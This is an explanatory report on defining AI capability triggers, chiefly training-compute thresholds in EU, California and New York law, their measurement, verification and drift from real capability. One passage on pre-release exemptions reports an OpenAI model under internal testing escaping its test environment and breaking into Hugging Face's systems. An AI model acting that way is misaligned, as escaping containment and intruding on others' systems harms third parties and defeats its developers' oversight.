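# AI capability triggers: definitions that can be used beforehand and settled afterwards

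## What a trigger definition must do

Governments, AI companies and forecasters often need to decide in advance when an AI development will count as having happened. A trigger is a defined event or level that sets off a duty, a response or a ruling once it is reached. For example, a speed limit is a trigger, and so is the flood depth at which an insurer pays out. Triggers have spread through AI policy because people writing laws and safety plans can't name the future model that will be dangerous. They can instead describe conditions and attach a consequence to them, without setting a date.

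Five kinds of trigger matter for AI. A compute threshold places duties on a developer whose model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), regulators in the European Union presume a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and it becomes a trigger when somebody ties a consequence to the result. An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance that if a model has a certain capability, a certain safeguard will be in place. A treaty trigger sets the point at which states become obliged to one another to do something, such as halt a training run, and some proposals define that point by the outcome they are meant to prevent. Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a forecasting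 question counts as answered.

### The parts of a trigger

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) uses the example of a rule US aviation regulators adopted in 1959, which bars anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after turning sixty. The rule has every part a trigger needs. The quantity is age, the level is sixty, and a birth certificate supplies the measurement. The aviation authority is the decider, which rules on whether a pilot has reached the level. Pilots can know decades ahead when they will reach it, and the consequence is that they must stop flying commercial airliners.

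AI triggers are rarely so complete, and they can differ even in what they measure. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for models that help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depended on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while DeepMind's threshold depended on how much extra harm people should expect from the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. It adds that companies often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

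A trigger can specify a quantity without saying how to measure it. Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a need for stronger safeguards. For one such level, a dramatic speed-up in AI research, the company gave a fairly precise quantity, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no indication of how it would measure it. It is also often unclear who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was founded by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

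Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compiled a similar list of parts from the promises of twelve developers. His categories for promises about evidence are the scope of evaluation, the trigger and its level, the method, the role of third parties, disclosure, and the consequence of a result. He has no separate category for when the answer becomes available, but one is needed because even a trigger that is otherwise well defined is of little use if the answer arrives after the response should have begun.

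### Usability, clarity and fit

Ex ante usability is how well people can tell, early enough to act, whether a model or event will reach the trigger. Let T be the date when the event happens or would happen, and let L be the lead time the response needs. A definition is usable if what people know at T − L shows whether the event will meet it. If securing a data centre takes nine months and the model is due in June, the developer needs to know by the previous September whether the model will reach the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for setting thresholds before development begins, saying that the most severe risks may take a lot of money and time to address.

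The answer need not be certain. Suppose that at T − L the best forecast puts the chance of meeting the definition at p, that preparing costs c, and that being caught unprepared costs h. Preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than c/h. A $50 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is therefore worth starting if the chance is above 5%. A definition becomes unusable when the evidence is so thin that sensible forecasters disagree about whether p exceeds c/h. Long lead times make this more likely because the decision has to be made earlier, when less is known. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

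Ex post clarity is how much independent judges with the full record would agree on whether the event met the definition. It can be measured as the probability that two judges picked at random agree, which is q² + (1 − q)² if a share q of the judges would rule yes. This probability is 0.82 when nine in ten rule the same way and 0.5 when they split evenly.

Such agreement figures overstate how clear a definition is when most of the cases are easy. Zhu had an AI model code three times whether developers had announced each change to their safety frameworks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the runs scored 0.86 across all the entries, but only 0.76 to 0.80 on the entries that left a real choice. Even the lower scores probably overstate the definition's clarity, because repeated runs of one model are hardly independent of each other.

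Fit is how closely a trigger tracks the danger or achievement it stands for. Most triggers rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real concern. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's terms for the errors this causes. A rule is overinclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is both, because it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

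These are separate properties, and a trigger can do well on one while failing another. Diver imagined a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel. Every pilot could tell in advance whether it applied, and every judge would agree, but it would not improve air safety. Another trigger might fire once an AI system has helped to kill more than 50 people, a number that lawmakers in California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk. It fits the danger well, and investigators could usually settle whether it had been met, but it gives no warning before the deaths. A trigger can also be usable without being clear. A company that can get a binding ruling from its regulator beforehand can plan around quite vague wording, even if ten independent judges would have disagreed about it.

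A definition can also stop serving its purpose while its wording stays clear. In 1991 US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers caught up, officials raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could still measure a computer against the limit, but the comparison no longer meant much. An adversary can create this mismatch on purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union planned missiles that would travel along an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit.

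### One model, three definitions

Suppose a government wants a developer to secure its servers against theft before finishing training any model that could guide an untrained person through a biological attack. Securing them takes nine months (L). The developer's next training run will start on 1 February and finish on 30 June (T). T − L is therefore the end of September, four months before the run begins.

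One official proposes a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In September the developer knows that it will have 100,000 chips, that each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but normally runs at 40% of that speed, and that the run will last 150 days. Multiplying these gives 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even at 25% of full speed the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁶, so the developer can already expect the run to cross the threshold. In July auditors can read the logs, and they will agree on the result if the definition specifies whether abandoned runs count.

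Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. A rival with better methods might build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations, while the developer has to secure its servers for a model that turns out to be poor at biology. The Frontier Model Forum raises both problems and recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

A colleague prefers an exam, which at least concerns the right subject: a score of at least 80% on 200 fixed questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. But in September there is no model to test. Extrapolating from its earlier models, the developer expects a score of 76%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the chance of reaching 80% is about three in ten. At the costs given earlier, a prudent developer would start securing its servers at once, but the regulator could not fine it for waiting, since no model has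 yet met the definition. How usable a definition is also depends on the response it triggers. If the response took only two weeks, the developer could test a nearly finished model in mid-June, and the exam would be far more usable.

How clearly the exam settles the question afterwards depends on its details. With 200 questions, chance alone commonly moves a score near 80% by about three points. A model with a search engine and ten attempts will score higher than the same model without them. Judges will agree on the result if the definition fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the body that runs the test. Otherwise, the developer and its critics can report honest scores on opposite sides of the threshold. The exam also becomes a poorer measure of the ability as it is used, because a developer that trains on similar questions can raise the score more than the ability itself. *Escaping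 AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this degradation of metrics under optimization pressure as a feature of the whole system that better tests alone will not fix.

The minister's own draft covers "a system that could cause a catastrophe". This names the right danger, but the developer has to guess what "could" means, in September and again in June. If any possibility counts, last year's models may already qualify; if a catastrophe must be likely, perhaps no model ever will. Even with the full record, the judges will agree that a system qualified only if a catastrophe follows, when it is too late to prevent it. If none follows, they will keep disputing what might have happened, so they can hardly ever establish that a system did not qualify.

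Vague wording can also match its purpose on paper and still fit it badly in use. Diver suggested testing a rule by giving a sample of its audience hypothetical cases to decide. Agreement among their answers would measure what he called transparency, which is close to clarity, and agreement with the answers the rulemaker wanted would measure congruence, his word for fit. If vague wording splits the audience evenly on a case, at most half of them can be giving the intended answer.

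Listing factors, such as knowledge of pathogens, capacity to act without supervision and number of users, might not repair the minister's draft. Diver tried this on a rule against pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk". He found that the list adds little if the meaning and weight of each factor stay open, and that fixing them produces a rule that either fits its purpose less well or is harder to apply.

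### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this choice as one between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving faster than is reasonable is a standard.

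Rules typically cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers must find out beforehand which speeds are dangerous on which roads. Standards tend to cost more to obey, since each driver has to work out what a court would later call reasonable. They also cost more to enforce, because the court must do the inquiry that the lawmakers skipped. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, a the saving each time somebody consults it before acting, and e the saving each time a court applies it. With n decisions and m court cases, the rule is cheaper overall when na + me is greater than F. Suppose F is $10 million, a is $100 and e is $20,000. The rule then saves $13 million over 50,000 decisions and 400 cases, which more than covers the cost of writing it, but only $25,000 over 50 decisions and one case. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that is common and similar from case to case,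 and standards to conduct that is rare and varied.

Kaplow also argued that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to comply. He distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, and restated the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be as simple as an age limit or as complex as pages of tables combining a pilot's age, blood pressure and flying hours. A judge applying a standard may likewise consider one fact or many.

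Cost alone seems to favor standards for frontier AI, because few developers train the largest models and each model differs from the last. The need for lead time favors rules. A standard guides conduct because people expect a later ruling. A driver who guesses wrong pays damages, and other drivers take more care. That works poorly where the harm is too great for anyone to compensate, or where a developer at T − L cannot predict the ruling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, accordingly uses compute as its main trigger, because compute is objective and permits early intervention. It concedes that compute is an indirect proxy for risk. It rejects capability evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot cover every possible danger, but keeps them for recalibrating the compute threshold.

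Compute thresholds are closest to the rule end of Kaplow's scale. A test score is also close to a rule if the whole procedure is fixed in advance. Forecasting questions are written to be similarly rule-like, with a person deciding whatever the wording missed. A treaty ban on an outcome is at the standard end, with the minister's draft. Company capability thresholds are harder to classify because developers publish them beforehand, like rules, but decide much of what they mean later. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it, concerned the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use them. Evaluators settle what counts as "significantly" only when they have a model in front of them. That makes the threshold largely a standard in Kaplow's terms, and if the evaluators work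 for the company, the developer is judging itself.

Drafters can choose different levels of specificity for different parts of a regime. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers separately how specific requirements should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary industry standards. A legislature could enact a broad duty and let a regulator set the numerical threshold. Someone would then have to keep that threshold up to date, as US officials did when they raised the supercomputer limit six times between 1994 and 2000.

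## Training compute thresholds in law

The European Union, California and New York have each set legal duties that apply when training an AI model takes more than a certain number of computing operations, as the US federal government did from October 2023 to January 2025. As of December 2026, the European and Californian thresholds are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All of them rely on the developer to calculate the number of operations.

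### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the rate at which chips perform them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A developer can estimate the compute for a whole training run from its hardware, as in the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips.

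Another method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more operations per parameter. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

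C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws.

The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, they performed 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more than the first estimate. The formula suits dense models like this one, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should be the number used per token.

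A developer knows most of these inputs before training begins, because it has to choose the size of the model, gather the data and reserve the chips. It is less certain how efficiently the chips will run and how long training will last, but this rarely matters to a developer far from the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that compute usually differs between developers by orders of magnitude, so they can tell whether a law covers them. Heim and Koessler add that the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

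### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality", a phrase few developers could apply to their own model with confidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

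According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the EU AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has heavier duties: it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can change the threshold without new primary legislation, and it can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

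The developer has to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission's *Article 52* page gives this wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. The duty to notify can therefore apply before the model meets the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before starting the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute for as long as the model is in use, since later training counts too.

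A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can offer actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

The outcome of a rebuttal is much harder to predict than the duty to notify. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change. In Kaplow's terms, the presumption is a rule, but the test for rebutting it is a standard. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations can be sure that it will have to notify. Whether it could then escape the other duties depends partly on what its rivals have released by that time, so a sensible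 developer would plan to comply with all of them.

#### The margin of error

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could correspond to a true total on either side of the threshold. At fourfold growth a year, a developer's largest runs would pass through that band in about five months, so few models should land in it. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model in the band crossed the threshold without either making a mistake.

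#### Modified models

When the original developer continues training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission counts a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 5 trillion tokens of further training. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large.

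If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modification that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore bring duties if the original model's compute is unknown, but not if the model is Llama.

The one-third test can also leave a model above the threshold with nobody responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the first company never reached the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls its test indicative, so it could still pursue the second company, though that company could not have known this from the one-third figure.

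These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

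### The United States

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 the first living example of a compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models and the results of their safety tests. Because the order covered planned work, it too could apply before training began. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

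California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The governor vetoed it. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

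SB 53 can apply before a model is finished because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has "initiated the training" of one and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The revenue condition is convenient because a company knows its revenue for the previous year before the year in which the condition applies begins.

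The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These factors are close to ex ante usability and ex post clarity, which lawmakers seldom write into statutes. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions.

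New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally set its compute thresholds in dollars instead of operations. It defined a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Dollar thresholds are harder to use than counts of operations because the same run costs less as chips improve, and a company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to assign to each run.

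When New York's governor signed the bill, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original text and brought the act close to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new compute threshold of 10²⁶, which includes later fine-tuning, and the $500 million revenue threshold are both the same as California's. New York's financial regulator can write further rules and enforce the act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), but developers already face the same compute threshold in California.

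### Where honest counts differ

Everyone agrees that the main training run counts toward a model's training compute, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for what else to include. It also noted that published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Legal totals include more than that run. The European guidelines specify in detail what to count, while SB 53 names only a few items.

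| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if discarded | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Not mentioned |
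| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on training and fine-tuning, and another 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for training. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. The developer exceeds California's threshold only if synthetic data counts there too. That is unclear, because the statute lists items the total "shall include" without ruling out others.

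Synthetic data can produce odd results even where the rule is clear. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to write 15 trillion tokens. If a developer keeps the best tenth and trains a model of 8 billion parameters on it, the training takes only 7 × 10²² operations, but the Commission also counts the writing of all 15 trillion tokens, including the discarded ones. That puts the small model over 10²⁵, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. If the same data were publicly accessible, the small model's total would be below even the 10²³ line. The developer could probably rebut the presumption, but this calculation is much less simple than the count that makes compute an attractive measure.

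Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid part of this problem by counting only pre-training compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of, and that measuring it again after every update was impractical. Their estimate dates from 2024, before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Excluding reinforcement learning would now omit a larger share of training compute, but including it means that a model can cross a threshold months after release, through an update that nobody considered a training run.

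A developer might plan a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations but abandon it at 6 × 10²⁵ because the results are poor. Under SB 53, no frontier model would exist, since none "was trained" with enough compute. But the developer may well be a frontier developer, because it started the training and intended to pass 10²⁶. Settling that requires evidence of the company's intent, which chip logs cannot provide. In the EU, the same developer would have notified the Commission about a model it never finished. If it later reused the partly trained parameters in another model, the compute used to train them would count toward the new model's total.

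Even when a model's training compute is known, it can be unclear whether the law covers the model. The AI Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release on the European market, although it requires notice before training ends. An OpenAI model under internal testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Chinese business site Huxiu then argued, in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), that the act's duties might not apply to such a model, however large. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating some internal use as a release, for example when the model is essential to a service that the company sells. California's duty to report on internal use applies whether or not the model is released.

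### Checking a reported figure

Heim and Koessler list external verification among the strengths of compute as a measure, because cloud companies could confirm how much a customer used without seeing its data or code. Regulators still depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's rules, the former federal order and Britain's voluntary system, and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total was right or that a developer had disclosed all its runs.

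Cloud billing records are the best evidence available today. From the 30.84 million chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, an auditor could calculate that the run took at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the total if the chips had always run at peak speed. Large training runs seldom exceed half of peak speed, so the auditor could conclude with some confidence that the total was below 10²⁶. It was almost certainly above 10²⁵, since the chips would otherwise have averaged less than a tenth of their peak speed. The auditor would also need to know which number format the chips used, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both equally.

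That calculation works for a run the auditor knows about. Ansari points out that each cloud company's billing records cover only its own services, and that they leave out developers' own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, and one set of classifiers was 95% accurate. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a developer that disguises its work, and they become less accurate when a developer spreads a run across several providers. Power meters can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation.

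Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 has counters, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. On that schedule, regulators would rely on developers' own figures into the 2030s.

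The EU at least receives a number and an account of how the developer reached it, and people who work with developers can report suspected violations through a confidential channel. SB 53 also provides for reports from employees, but developers do not have to disclose a new model's training compute, although they must publish other details, such as the languages it supports. A company that wrongly believes it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and so fell below the threshold, may never identify itself.

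### How many models the lines have caught

In mid-2025 the technology site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lowest threshold, 10²³ operations, and another 126 that were possibly above it. Models above this threshold are large enough to count as general-purpose, but most of the EU's additional duties for systemic risk would not have applied to those below 10²⁵.

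The first enforcement figures are counts of developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the formal requests that the AI Office sent to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Huxiu put the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported that the Commission had not published the full list. Recipients whose models posed systemic risk received extra questions, so the figure of more than 30 is not a count of developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

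Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. Such a list would let outsiders compare the official classification with their own estimates. Anyone can estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B from its parameter count and number of training tokens, because Meta published both. The companies with the most advanced models rarely publish either figure, so outsiders must infer training compute from chips, spending and performance.

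## Why compute and capability come apart

A developer can usually tell in advance whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and an auditor with the right records can usually confirm it afterwards. But the amount of compute can be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler describe three links between compute and risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The links also shift over time, and the threshold in the statute does not change with them.

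*The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that fails because it relies on a proxy. One of its cases is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress added royalties to the price of machines that make digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital audio tape, and its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Record companies later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. The court found that the act did not apply, because the Rio copied music from hard drives. It acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which was less than six years old. The definition was clear enough for a court to apply, but people had begun to copy music in a way it didn't cover. Compute thresholds can fail in the same way, because AI models can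 become more capable without more training compute.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training. If the compute that a capability needs falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. If g is 3, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. About five weeks after that, it needs less than 10²⁵, and a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching either the American or the European threshold.

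*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, but estimates vary widely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The main estimate in that pool concerns the compute needed to run a finished model, so the result is only a rough guide to training. Tadepalli also reports a training-based estimate from 2024, in which Anson Ho and others found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (about 2.7-fold a year), with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year).

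| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until the need falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 7.5-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 years |

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, where the 2024 work implied 22,000-fold. It attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the transformer, which most language models now use. The gain also depends on scale. For tiny models that take 10¹⁶ operations to train, it might be only 20-fold over the decade. If most progress comes from rare breakthroughs, a ten-year average is of little use for predicting the next two years.

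Chips are also getting cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year for the same number of operations. More developers can therefore afford 10²⁵ operations, although the lower price doesn't change what those operations can achieve. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, on what they called an optimistic assumption about prices. After two years of both trends, the same capability would cost about $4.6 million.

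A fixed compute threshold therefore misses newer models that reach the original level of capability with less compute, and catches a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though the exact figures are uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress among the leading models.

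Epoch attributes this to OpenAI moving its effort from pre-training to post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, they learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match what had taken $200 million of pre-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

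A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the earlier GPT trend.

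Epoch estimates that OpenAI's overall spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of it was for experiments, which developers need not count under the EU's guidelines. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5.

### Compute spent when a model is used

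Running a finished model is called inference. More inference can produce better answers, because the model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take a thousand times as many. The model's training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases.

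Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites an estimate that improvements made after pre-training, including some that use extra inference, raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate. At the upper end, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

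A count made at the end of training cannot include compute used afterwards, because people, often customers, decide later how much to use. Better software around the model has a similar effect. Letting a model search the web or consult long documents may make it much more useful for a specialised task while hardly changing its training total.

### Learning from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training text toward a model's total, but they do not list the training of the larger model that generated it. Epoch asks whether the small model's total should include that compute too.

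Leaving out the compute used to train the larger model understates what went into the small model distilled from it. Including that compute would put every model distilled from one trained with 10²⁶ operations above the threshold, even a small model built to sort customer complaints. Before it was rewritten, New York's RAISE Act avoided this choice by giving distilled models a separate threshold.

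Distillation and better algorithms help capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that capabilities first seen in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. If a law is meant to supervise a capability permanently, a threshold that only the first model with that capability reaches will not be enough.

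### Narrow models

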